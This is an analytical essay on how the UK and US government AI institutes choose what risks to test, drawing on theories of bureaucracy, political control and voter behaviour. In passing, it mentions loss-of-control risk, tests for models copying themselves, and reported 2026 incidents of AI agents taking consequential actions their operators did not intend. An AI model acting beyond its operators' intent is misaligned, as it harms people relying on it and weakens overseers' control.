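# How government AI institutes choose their missions and tasks: what theories of bureaucracy predict

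## AI institutes and the two kinds of risk they could work on

An AI institute is a government body that mainly tests and studies advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and several other governments followed. Both bodies have since changed their names, so they are called the UK institute and the US institute here. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, publish some of what they find, and advise ministers, officials and the companies.

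AI institutes cannot test for everything. An institute could work on frequent, visible harms, such as an algorithm that turns down more applicants from one ethnic group, or fraud that uses cloned voices. It could also work on rare catastrophic risks, meaning very large-scale events that have seldom or never happened, such as a biological attack by people who got their instructions from a model. Researchers in public administration have long asked the more general question of why an agency does some of the work its instructions allow and neglects the rest. They have looked for explanations in the agency's staff and culture, the politicians who direct it, the results it can measure, and its outside supporters and reputation.

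### What the institutes do, and what they lack

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives a good early description of these institutes. It covers seven jurisdictions and identifies the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" built on one model. The description is now dated, but the features the three bodies shared are still useful to know. All three were government bodies with technical experts at their core and no regulatory powers. Their mandate was the safety of advanced AI, and other departments handled the rest of AI policy. Their work centred on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. They also did research, helped with technical standards and cooperated with other governments. Most of this work relied on evaluations too, since officials in two countries need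 a shared way of measuring a model to compare their findings.

The three institutes were less alike in practice. By October 2024, only the UK institute had published much concrete evaluation work. It had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had detailed plans, $10 million and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute planned to use tests that other institutes had developed and to do no research and development of its own. Any comparison has to account for the gap in resources, because a dozen people must leave out much that a hundred could cover. By mid-2026 the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

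This work mostly produces documents and software. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. In October 2026, its website featured a finding that recent models anyone can download were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Ministers use such results. The AI minister's statement to Parliament that September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute's directors also advise the prime minister directly, as in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

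The US institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and some of its output looks accordingly like a standards body's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, is a draft guide that went out for public comment in November. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.)

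An institute of this kind usually cannot make a company do anything. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the UK science and technology department's founding paper for its institute, states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that a ministerial decision, not a statute, created the institute, and that it cannot compel a developer to disclose, change or withhold a model. The US institute also works through voluntary agreements. Voluntary access can still be extensive, since NIST (2026) reported in May that developers frequently hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

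Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in the lack of powers. A small expert body that decides nothing about budgets or licences can skip a lot of procedure and stay out of some political fights. They also suspected that companies cooperated partly because they feared stronger enforcement if they refused. The exception in their comparison was the European Union's AI Office, which runs evaluations but also regulates the AI market across the EU. In Britain, the lack of powers has since been disputed. By October 2026, as calls for regulation grew louder, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

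The lack of a statute probably affects how an institute picks its work as much as the lack of powers does. A food regulator has to inspect what the law tells it to inspect and handle the applications it receives. An AI institute has no such caseload, so its staff are unusually free to decide what to test, but they have unusually little they can cite in their defence when a minister wants them to test something else. Ministers can also move the whole institute to another department. In July 2026 the British government announced that it would scrap the parent department of its AI institute, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

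### Frequent or rare, security or not

Critics had already told the first institutes that they specialised too much. Some of them, Araujo and colleagues note, thought the institutes neglected fairness and bias. People who make this complaint often put it as a contrast between "societal harms" and "security risks", and it is tempting to hear that as the contrast between frequent harms and rare ones. The two contrasts cut across each other:

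| | The government treats it as national security or crime | The government does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | AI-enabled fraud; AI-made images of child sexual abuse | A hiring or lending algorithm that discriminates |
| **Rare and very large** | A biological or chemical attack with a model's help | A market crash that many AI trading systems set off by making the same error |

People often forget the top left cell, which contains security risks that already cause frequent harm. In a February 2025 letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, described the institute's focus on risks "with security implications" and gave as examples chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle 2025). Fraud and child sexual abuse have new victims every day, whereas no known mass-casualty attack has yet depended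 on an AI model. An institute that shifts its focus from "society" to "security" therefore does not necessarily shift from frequent harms to rare ones, and could in principle spend its entire budget on fraud.

The priorities that DSIT set out in 2023 do not fit a single division either. One group, "dual-use capabilities", ranged from cybercrime to weapons acquisition, so it spans both rows of the security column. Another, "societal impacts", covered bias, discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation, and belongs mostly in the top right cell. A third was the strength of safeguards, which help against nearly any risk.

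The fourth was loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does, and it is hard to place. In 2023 DSIT described evaluations for it as a way to avoid accidents, which seems to put it in the right-hand column. But in February 2025 Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute, by then a *security* institute, would be critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The official web page for the US institute, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it will focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

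A security risk here means one that a government assigns to national security or crime, so its place in the grid depends on the government as well as on the harm. The rows are not fixed either, because small failures of control now happen, however likely or unlikely a large one is. Narayan told Parliament of several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended.

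Keeping both dimensions is useful because different pressures could push an agency along each. A minister who cares about national security pushes it toward the left-hand column, and may not mind which row. A treasury that wants countable results might push it toward the top row, where it can add up victims and losses, regardless of column. Someone who uses a single scale from bias to bioweapons cannot tell these two pressures apart.

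### Mandate, task, output and outcome

"What an institute works on" can mean at least four things. A mandate is the official assignment an agency receives through a statute, an order or a minister. A task is what its staff do day to day. An output is what they produce, and an outcome is the change their work makes in the world.

A chemistry test released in October 2026 has all four. The US institute's mandate includes leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. Part of the task, shared with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, was to work out how much a novice could learn from a model about chemistry with both good and bad uses. The output was DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale has put to roughly 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models got about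 half the questions right and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

The outcome would be a prevented chemical attack, and nobody can count attacks that never happen. The outcome also depends on developers tightening their safeguards in response to the test, which the institute cannot order them to do.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. The mandate, at least in its present wording, would also have allowed biology or hacking. Theories of bureaucracy differ on who typically makes such a choice, a researcher inside an agency or an official above it.

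### What would count as evidence

The question is which forces predict where an institute puts its effort: its staff and culture, the politicians who oversee it, the pull of measurable work, or its supporters and reputation. Scholars developed these theories by studying older agencies, such as prisons, police forces and disaster-relief bodies, so any prediction about an AI institute is an inference from their work. Rost uses political theory to assess whether the UK institute's authority is legitimate and accountable, which is a separate question from why its staff test for one danger and not another.

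An institute's effort is visible in where its people and money go. A new team is fairly strong evidence because it commits staff to a subject. The British government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, for example, announced a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. Budgets would be better evidence if institutes broke them down by subject, but a total such as £66 million a year doesn't show the split. Publications are the easiest to count, but a count will tend to understate work on weapons. The US institute's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and a researcher who finds that a model gives good advice on nerve agents has reasons to withhold the details.

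Official names are weaker evidence than any of these. They have changed as follows.

| Institute | From | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| UK | April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce |
| UK | September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| UK | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute |
| UK | 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute |
| US | November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute |
| US | 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
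| US | By 28 October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The June 2025 date is when the commerce secretary made the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The exact date of the American institute's latest renaming is unclear, but it was no later than 28 October 2026, when FedScoop called the institute "recently renamed".

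That last change is a good reason not to infer an institute's work from its name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order covers the websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of every executive department, and the Departments of State and Energy have also been changing their vocabulary. The institute's new name very likely follows from that order, and if so it carries almost no information about what the institute's staff test. The UK institute's name calls for similar caution, because more than a year after "security" replaced "safety" in it, the institute still listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas,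 alongside cyber misuse.

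## How staff, first tasks and culture set what an agency does

The best-known account of why agencies do the work they do is *Bureaucracy* (1989), by the American political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson began with the people at the bottom of the organisation, whom he called operators, such as the police officer on patrol, the inspector in the factory and the clerk at the benefits counter. In an AI institute, the operators are the researchers who build and run evaluations. Wilson claimed that operators' tasks often don't follow from an agency's official goals, because the goals are too vague to direct anyone's work.

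### From vague goals to a sense of mission

Some agency goals are too vague for officials to work out their tasks from them. One of the State Department's goals was to "promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States", which doesn't determine which cables an official should write this week. Other goals are clear but conflict. If a welfare office pays every claim within 24 hours, it will almost certainly pay more people who don't qualify, and Wilson pointed out that no objective standard settles how much error to accept for more speed. Managers don't reliably settle what their subordinates should do either, because they have to attend to the rules that legislatures and courts impose on hiring, buying and spending. This leaves other forces to shape the work.

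One of those forces is the situation operators face. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, look for both safety and health hazards. A missing guardrail is easy to see, but an inspector will struggle to prove during a visit that a chemical causes disease twenty years later, even though the chemical may do far more damage. So inspectors concentrated on clear violations that they could easily write up, according to davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed the book on the forum LessWrong.

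Operators also bring their own ideas. The agency that ran the Marshall Plan recruited people from different backgrounds, who arrived with competing ideas of what the job was. Professional training has a similar effect. At the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, lawyers tended to favour clear violations that they could soon take to trial, because trial experience helps a lawyer's career. Economists cared more about whether a case would help consumers, and were more willing to spend years on a large one. Although both professions worked under the same statutes, the cases the commission brought depended partly on which had more influence. Interest groups can also define an agency's tasks, especially when the agency is young.

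The last force is culture, by which Wilson meant a lasting way of thinking about the agency's central tasks and how its people should deal with one another. When operators and managers broadly share and endorse that view, the agency has a mission. This makes managing much easier. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* explains that staff with a clear sense of mission know how to do the job properly and which shortcuts they may take, so they don't need close supervision.

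An agency's culture also has a drawback, because work outside the mission tends to get less money, less able people and less attention from senior staff. "Every culture has a blind spot," Wilson wrote, in a passage that *Marine Corps Culture* applies to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Marines train mostly to close with an enemy and destroy him. In 2008, almost seven years into the Afghan war, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, still had to argue that fighting should, where possible, come second to better governance and economic aid.

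Wilson's clearest case is the Social Security Administration. Its staff liked getting pension cheques to old people on time, and were pleased when the offices began to open on evenings and weekends. Then Congress gave the agency disability benefits to administer. For counter staff this was close to the opposite job, although it looked like a natural extension of the old one because it also consisted of sending money to people who needed it. They had been paying anyone over a certain age, and now had to decide whether each applicant was really too disabled to work, and turn many of them down. The agency missed its deadlines, morale collapsed, and quarrels with Congress went on for years.

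The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because its agents solved crimes and drug trafficking can't be solved the way a kidnapping can. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. These cases count against the view that officials always want bigger budgets. According to davekasten, they show the real point of the book, which is that agencies mostly want to go on doing what they already do.

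Operators don't control everything an agency does, though. *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, Donald Kettl's essay in The Regulatory Review, uses Wilson's scheme to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail. A NASA manager rejected the warning, and the agency's top executives never heard it. The engineers' training determined what they checked but had no effect on how NASA handled their warning. The same could happen to an evaluator's finding about a model.

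### Why first hires and first tasks last

An agency's first employees have no predecessors to copy, so they try something and keep it if it works. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, the management scholar Edgar Schein defines culture as a pattern of assumptions that a group develops while coping with its early problems, considers valid because it worked well enough, and therefore teaches to newcomers as the correct way to think. Newcomers learn the solution but not the problem it addressed, so they may never find out that their predecessors could have chosen something else.

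In *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design and Performance*, Besley and Persson present an economic model of the same process in which the identity that managers pick up through socialisation also affects which mission the organisation chooses. Recruitment presumably strengthens this loop, because staff tend to hire people who can do the agency's existing work, and people apply to agencies whose work they admire.

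The US Forest Service is the standard example of how long this can last. According to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, its founders modelled it on European forestry and gave it a philosophy of production and scientific management, and most of its professional staff were forestry school graduates until the 1970s. Congress passed laws in 1960, 1974 and 1976 requiring the service to manage its land for several purposes besides timber. Timber output nevertheless stayed high into the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the first of these laws, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

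In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) uses the Forest Service as his main example of an agency that neglects its secondary goals, which he attributes partly to the professional orientation of its staff. The staff eventually changed because planning laws required several disciplines to work together, so the service had to hire people who were not foresters. Brown and Harris thought the resulting shift in employees' values could matter a good deal for forest policy. I would not rely too heavily on this case.

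Sawmill owners and members of Congress from timber districts wanted the logs as much as the foresters did, so the foresters' training can't fully explain the logging.

The American intelligence agencies before September 2001 are a harder test, since nearly everyone in charge agreed that terrorism was a growing threat. Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) collects 340 recommendations for intelligence reform from a dozen studies published between 1991 and 2001. By the time of the attacks, only 10% had led to successful reform and 79% had led to no action. In the late 1990s George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ordered that officials serve a tour in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks. Every agency ignored the order, including the CIA, which Tenet ran. When agencies did fill the exchange posts, they often sent mediocre people, much as Wilson would have expected. But Zegart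 attributes the overall failure only partly to the agencies' habits and culture. The other two causes she gives are the self-interest of politicians, who gain little from reorganising intelligence agencies, and the fragmented structure of American government.

### Does culture explain anything?

It is circular to say that the FBI avoided drug cases because it had a culture of solving crimes, if the evidence for that culture is that the FBI preferred crimes it could solve. Some definitions of culture make this mistake easy. Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren (2015), who write about regulators, define culture as shared beliefs and the actions those beliefs guide. That definition may be useful to a manager, but a theorist who counts actions as part of culture can't use culture to explain them.

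Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's book, makes the related criticism that Wilson's categories explain an agency's behaviour only if an observer can tell beforehand which category it belongs to. The National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) described the empirical findings on organisational culture as few and scattered.

The best reply is to set culture aside for now and measure something that exists before the behaviour, such as a person's profession. In *When Professionals Lead*, Teodoro (2014) studied American local water utilities, all of which must obey the Safe Drinking Water Act. He surveyed their chief executives to find out which were professional engineers, then compared their answers with the federal Environmental Protection Agency's data on violations. Utilities led by engineers broke the law significantly less often than the others.

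The result avoids circular reasoning because the data on executives' professions and utilities' violations come from separate sources. It also fits the theory because engineers helped develop the act, so its rules reflect what engineers already consider good practice. Teodoro doesn't conclude that engineers are more law-abiding in general, and he warns that a profession can hinder a policy that goes against its norms. The weakness is that executives weren't assigned to utilities at random, so a well-run utility may be more likely to hire an engineer.

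His earlier study, *Contingent Professionalism* (2010), found that how the executive got the job also matters. Utilities were more likely to adopt water prices that encourage conservation, an idea then spreading through the profession, when their head had been hired from outside than when their head had been promoted from within. An outsider arrives with a reputation and a mandate to do something new. Nearly all senior staff at AI institutes are outsiders in this sense, because the institutes are too young to have promoted many of their own people.

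Nextgov's *Professional values and government outputs* (2014) recalls a comparison of safety regulators who made surprisingly similar decisions despite political differences around them. It attributes this to most of them being safety and health experts who had learned the same protective values in training.

Lipsky, however, who wrote about front-line workers such as teachers and police officers, argued that their social backgrounds don't persuasively explain how they treat clients. He quoted the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who had reviewed studies of doctors and concluded that their immediate work environment explained some important parts of their performance much better than their education did. If the same holds for AI institutes, whom an institute hires matters less than the conditions they work in. A sociologist with early access to a new model, a deadline before its release and a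 toolkit for running tests might end up testing capabilities, as their colleagues do.

Wilson gave weight to both, and he thought officials' political beliefs mattered rather little. The reviewer in Reason objected that officials choose their agencies and decide whether to stay, so an agency's staff are not a random sample of people with a given ideology. This objection has some force for an AI institute whose recruits could mostly earn far more at an AI company, because people who take the pay cut probably care about a particular danger.

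### Who works at the two institutes

On its recruitment page, the UK institute (AISI) says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It calls its mission "ambitious and urgent" and promises a structure inside government that can operate like a startup. Staff have also come from the security agencies. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026).

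*The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes the early US institute from the inside. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on aligning models (getting them to pursue what their developers intend), joined in April 2024 to run the technical side. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, started the same day as roughly the fifth employee, and Stanford paid his salary because the institute had almost no money of its own. Christiano was still there in mid-2026, as head of AI safety. By then the White House had removed a later director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

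The table lists these backgrounds and the work each would make attractive. The last column is an inference from what people with each background know how to do.

| Background | UK institute | US institute | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Christiano, from OpenAI | Tests of what the newest models can do |
| Alignment research | Teams on alignment and control | Christiano again | Loss of control, deception by models |
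| Security agencies | Interim director from GCHQ | No early hire that Reich mentions | Cyber-attacks, hostile states |
| Standards bodies | No comparable parent body | NIST, which houses the institute | Shared methods, guides, terminology |
| Social science and philosophy | Large experiments on persuasion | Reich, on loan from Stanford | Effects on people, professional norms |

Reich himself is a small example of the theory. He thought AI was an immature profession with few of the norms that medicine and law have built up, and he hoped to use the institute to speed up its development. One might expect a political philosopher to see the job this way. The institute's main work was different, and he returned to other projects in January 2025.

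The training of a frontier-model researcher suits some risks much better than others. Someone who has spent years at an AI company knows how to draw out the most a model can do, get past its safeguards, and write a test that will still be hard for next year's model. These skills transfer directly to work on hacking, biology and loss of control, but they help very little in finding out whether a bank's algorithm turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group. An investigator of that question needs the bank's lending records, some knowledge of discrimination law and a way to make the bank cooperate, and has no use for early access to an unreleased model, which is the most valuable thing an institute has.

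First tasks have pushed in the same direction, at least in the United States. Before the institute existed, the Biden White House had persuaded the leading companies to submit new models for voluntary testing, mainly for dangers involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks and models copying themselves. Reich says that the government created the institute chiefly to design and run those tests. So politicians chose the subject, then hired Christiano and his colleagues because they were good at it. The American case therefore can't show by itself whether the first task or the staff mattered more.

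Britain is a somewhat better test case because DSIT's 2023 plan for the UK institute listed societal impacts alongside dangerous capabilities from the start. The institute's work on societal questions included a study in *Science* of how conversational models persuade people. The study's design is close to a capability test because researchers vary the model and its training, then measure how far people's opinions move. An institute full of model evaluators will probably choose social questions that it can study in this way.

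### What the theory predicts for AI institutes

An institute whose operators come from frontier AI research is likely to drift towards testing dangerous capabilities, whatever its mandate says. It can do so without disobeying anyone because mandates in this field are broad. An evaluator who may work on fraud, bias or bioweapons can choose the subject where her skills are most useful.

If ministers are in charge, the prediction is different, most clearly for fraud. Peter Kyle named fraud and child sexual abuse among the UK institute's concerns in 2025. If a minister controlled the institute's work, it would put a good deal of effort into both. Researchers from AI companies should find them less attractive, because a criminal can clone a voice with a cheap and fairly old model, and measuring the newest model's abilities is a poor guide to how many pensioners lose their savings. The staff theory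 therefore predicts that work on fraud will stay small relative to the prominence of fraud in official speeches, unless the institute brings in people from the police, the banks or the Home Office to do it.

A second test is loss of control over AI, which the US institute's official page doesn't list among its examples of risks. If staff set the tasks, an institute whose head of AI safety is an alignment researcher should keep studying it anyway, perhaps under another heading such as cybersecurity or the reliability of agents.

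Teams working on subjects outside an agency's mission may well survive, but without much influence. *Offices of Goodness: Influence Without Authority in Federal Agencies* (Schlanger, 2014) examines offices that Congress or a president has placed inside an agency to promote a value that is not central to it. A unit for bias and discrimination inside a capability-testing institute would be in much the same position. The signs to look for, based on Wilson's account, are whether the unit gets senior people and whether it grows when the institute does.

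The theory also predicts that new orders change an agency's tasks slowly unless its staff change too. Reich reported in March 2025 that the large majority of the people hired under Biden had stayed on under Trump and, as far as he knew, were doing the same work. Sources told Transformer in mid-2026 that the institute was still testing frontier models as it always had. Both reports fit the prediction but support it only weakly, because the new administration also cared about weapons and cyber-attacks and so had little reason to order anything very different.

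Staff do not always resist orders they dislike. In *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, Golden (2000) studied how career officials in four federal agencies responded to the Reagan administration and found that resistance varied a good deal. Lawyers in the Civil Rights Division argued with their new superiors, while staff at the Food and Nutrition Service put up little opposition.

An AI institute may also change faster than the Forest Service did. Foresters joined for life, while AI researchers change jobs every few years, some institute staff are on loan, and Reich stayed for nine months. In a body of a few dozen people, a minister who wants different work could get it within a year or two by choosing the replacements, without persuading the existing staff. But high turnover could also preserve the original mission if the replacements keep coming from the same three or four companies.

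## How presidents, ministers and legislatures steer an agency

Political scientists usually use a model from economics to analyse politicians' power over an agency. In this model, a principal, such as a president, minister or legislature, gives a task to an agent, here the agency, and tries to get the agent to do it as the principal wants.

Waterman and Wood (1992) explain in *What Do We Do With Applied Research?* why agencies are hard to steer. Officials often have different goals from politicians and know far more about the work. Politicians can monitor officials, but Waterman and Wood thought that they generally did it badly. Politicians check only occasionally, and they depend on the agency or other interested parties for information. When experts disagree, politicians have no independent way to tell who is right. This last problem is worse than usual at an AI institute. If its evaluators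 tell a minister that a new model gives novices little help with nerve agents, hardly anyone in the minister's office could tell whether the test was hard or easy.

Tighter control can also leave an agency with less expertise. Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, covers a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which some officials work only for the salary ("slackers") and others care strongly about policy ("zealots"). Expertise takes effort to acquire and usually earns more in the private sector. Slackers won't acquire it in government, and zealots will do so only if they get some freedom to decide policy. The principal must therefore choose between obedient staff who know little and expert staff with strong views of their own. The model leaves out neutral experts, who surely exist, but it fits an AI institute fairly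 well, because a minister who dictates every test may lose the people able to run the tests.

### Five instruments

Appointments are the most direct way to steer an agency. A new head can drop projects, promote some people and move others aside without a new law. American presidents now make political appointments in places they used to leave alone. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced*, the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had no political appointees exempt from Senate confirmation for much of 2009 to 2021, and now has seven. But *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* points out that presidents also hand out jobs to reward supporters, and argues that this can make an agency harder to control.

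Budgets are a less precise way to steer an agency. If a legislature cuts an institute's budget by a fifth, the director decides which team shrinks, unless the legislature also ties funds to particular subjects.

Reorganisation puts an agency under a different superior, as happened to the UK institute in 2026, or breaks it up. It can also change the purpose its staff serve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *USDA Reorganization* describes how the farm lobby backed a redesign of the US Department of Agriculture to make the department's bureaus more responsive to farmers and less attached to their own missions.

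McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) divided political control into oversight (monitoring, rewarding and punishing officials) and administrative procedures, which constrain an agency in advance. If an agency must publish a draft for comment, for example, opponents can object before it is final. But agencies write many procedures themselves. Magazinnik cites Rachel Potter's argument that an agency often acts first, and may restrict itself in ways that suit it. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, was more than 2,400 pages long but did not settle whether patients would pay for contraception, so the health department decided this by rule.

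Control over publication matters more for an AI institute than for most agencies, because reports are much of what it produces. A government can take down web pages, require officials to get approval for public statements, or decline to release findings. *EPA Under Siege*, by EDGI, a network that tracks environmental agencies, reports that Stephen Harper's government in Canada (2006 to 2015) targeted science as well as environmental policy. Controls on publication change what outsiders can see but may change nothing else, so an institute that stops publishing on a subject may still be studying it.

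### What a new chairman did to trucking

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, compared several of these instruments. They counted what each of seven American agencies did over time and looked for shifts after political interventions in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven agencies responded. Appointments had the most effect, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

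Their trucking example, published the following year, shows how the method works. A firm needed an operating certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enter interstate trucking. Waterman and Wood obtained monthly figures for 1980 to 1990 through a freedom of information request.

| When | What happened | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980 | The restrictive law of 1935 still applied | About 1,000 a month |
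| July 1980 | Congress made entry much easier | Up about 300%, with 2,000 to 6,000 in each of the next 12 months |
| June 1981 | Reagan appointed Reese Taylor as chairman | Down 28% in the month after |
| Following months | The law stayed the same | Settled about 66% below the level that followed the 1980 law |

Applications fell abruptly, starting with Taylor's appointment. Taylor and other officials said the market had room for only so many trucking firms, but a saturated market would have caused a gradual decline with no particular starting date. Taylor had also removed or sidelined officials who supported deregulation. If the 1980 law had raised the monthly figure to about 4,000, a fall of 66% would leave about 1,400. So a new chairman reversed most of the increase that Congress had brought about a year earlier, without a change in the statute.

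It is less clear how far this applies to an AI institute. The seven agencies faced the same change of president, and in trucking the 1980 law changed the numbers at least as much as the appointment did. A chairman can also slow down approvals within a month, because the same staff can issue fewer certificates, but a new director can't turn biologists into fraud investigators that quickly.

Agencies also sometimes resist. Wood had earlier studied how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced clean air law under Reagan. According to a summary on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, Reagan's campaign against the agency reduced regulation for a while, but Wood concluded that politicians and officials each had some control. Public disapproval also mattered. EDGI recounts that by late 1983, as disapproval grew, the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, and 21 other political appointees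 had resigned, and the administration was trying to restore the agency's leadership, resources and mission.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Politicians who have appointed a director still need to find out what the director does. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways to do this. In a "police patrol", legislators and their staff look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency and challenge its decisions, such as access to information and the right to go to court. Legislators then step in when somebody complains.

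McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected will prefer "fire alarms", where they respond to complaints, to "police patrols", where they look for problems themselves. Patrols can take up time on matters that no voter cares about, while a complaint comes from someone who does care, will be grateful for help, and has already done the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress could have a good deal of control over agencies while appearing to neglect them.

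However, Congress also oversees agencies without waiting for an alarm. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) found that it does so much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. Hall and Miler (2008) add that an alarm about an agency has no effect until an individual legislator decides to intervene.

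The choice of method affects which harms get attention. Bawn (1994) observes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that those who sound the alarm are by definition groups affected by an agency's decisions. An organised group already understands those decisions and has a reputation to lose if it exaggerates, so legislators have some reason to believe it. Unorganised people first have to spend time and money finding out what the agency did. The victims of a future biological attack are worse off than either, because nobody knows who they are. By contrast, people who lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam can write to their member of Parliament, and their banks have trade associations.

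Harms with living victims don't always set off fire alarms. When an algorithm refuses someone a loan, that person usually sees only the refusal. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and it took journalists at ProPublica to document that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Rost notes that there is still no systematic way to report errors in such tools, whereas the US regulator of medical devices keeps a database of adverse events. Fire alarms should therefore push an AI institute to work on fraud more than on discrimination, although both harms are frequent.

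### Whether voters reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied what politicians gain from acting before and after a disaster. They compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in vote share. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within a single term.

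Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much preparedness spending saves. A 1% increase over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 saved per dollar spent, in one cycle alone. They then added the savings in later years, using a 4% interest rate and assuming that projects lose 6% of their value annually, and estimated that each dollar saves about $15 in total. These are averages, so an additional project might save less. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

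In the study, voters rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments. Relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes even though the work was visible. The distinction between relief and preparedness therefore doesn't match the one between frequent, visible harms and rare catastrophes. An AI institute makes no direct payments to voters. A test for voice-cloning fraud and a test for help with pathogens are both forms of preparedness, so on this evidence neither should win votes. The study suggests that a minister has little electoral reason to fund an AI institute at all, but it is less informative about which risks the institute should study.

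Later research casts doubt on the claim that voters undervalue prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, of whom 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real elections, voters approved 82% of state legislatures' referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of all state legislatures' referendums, though only 11 were about preparedness. Participants in *Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment about a fictional community facing a flood, didn't support relief more than prevention.

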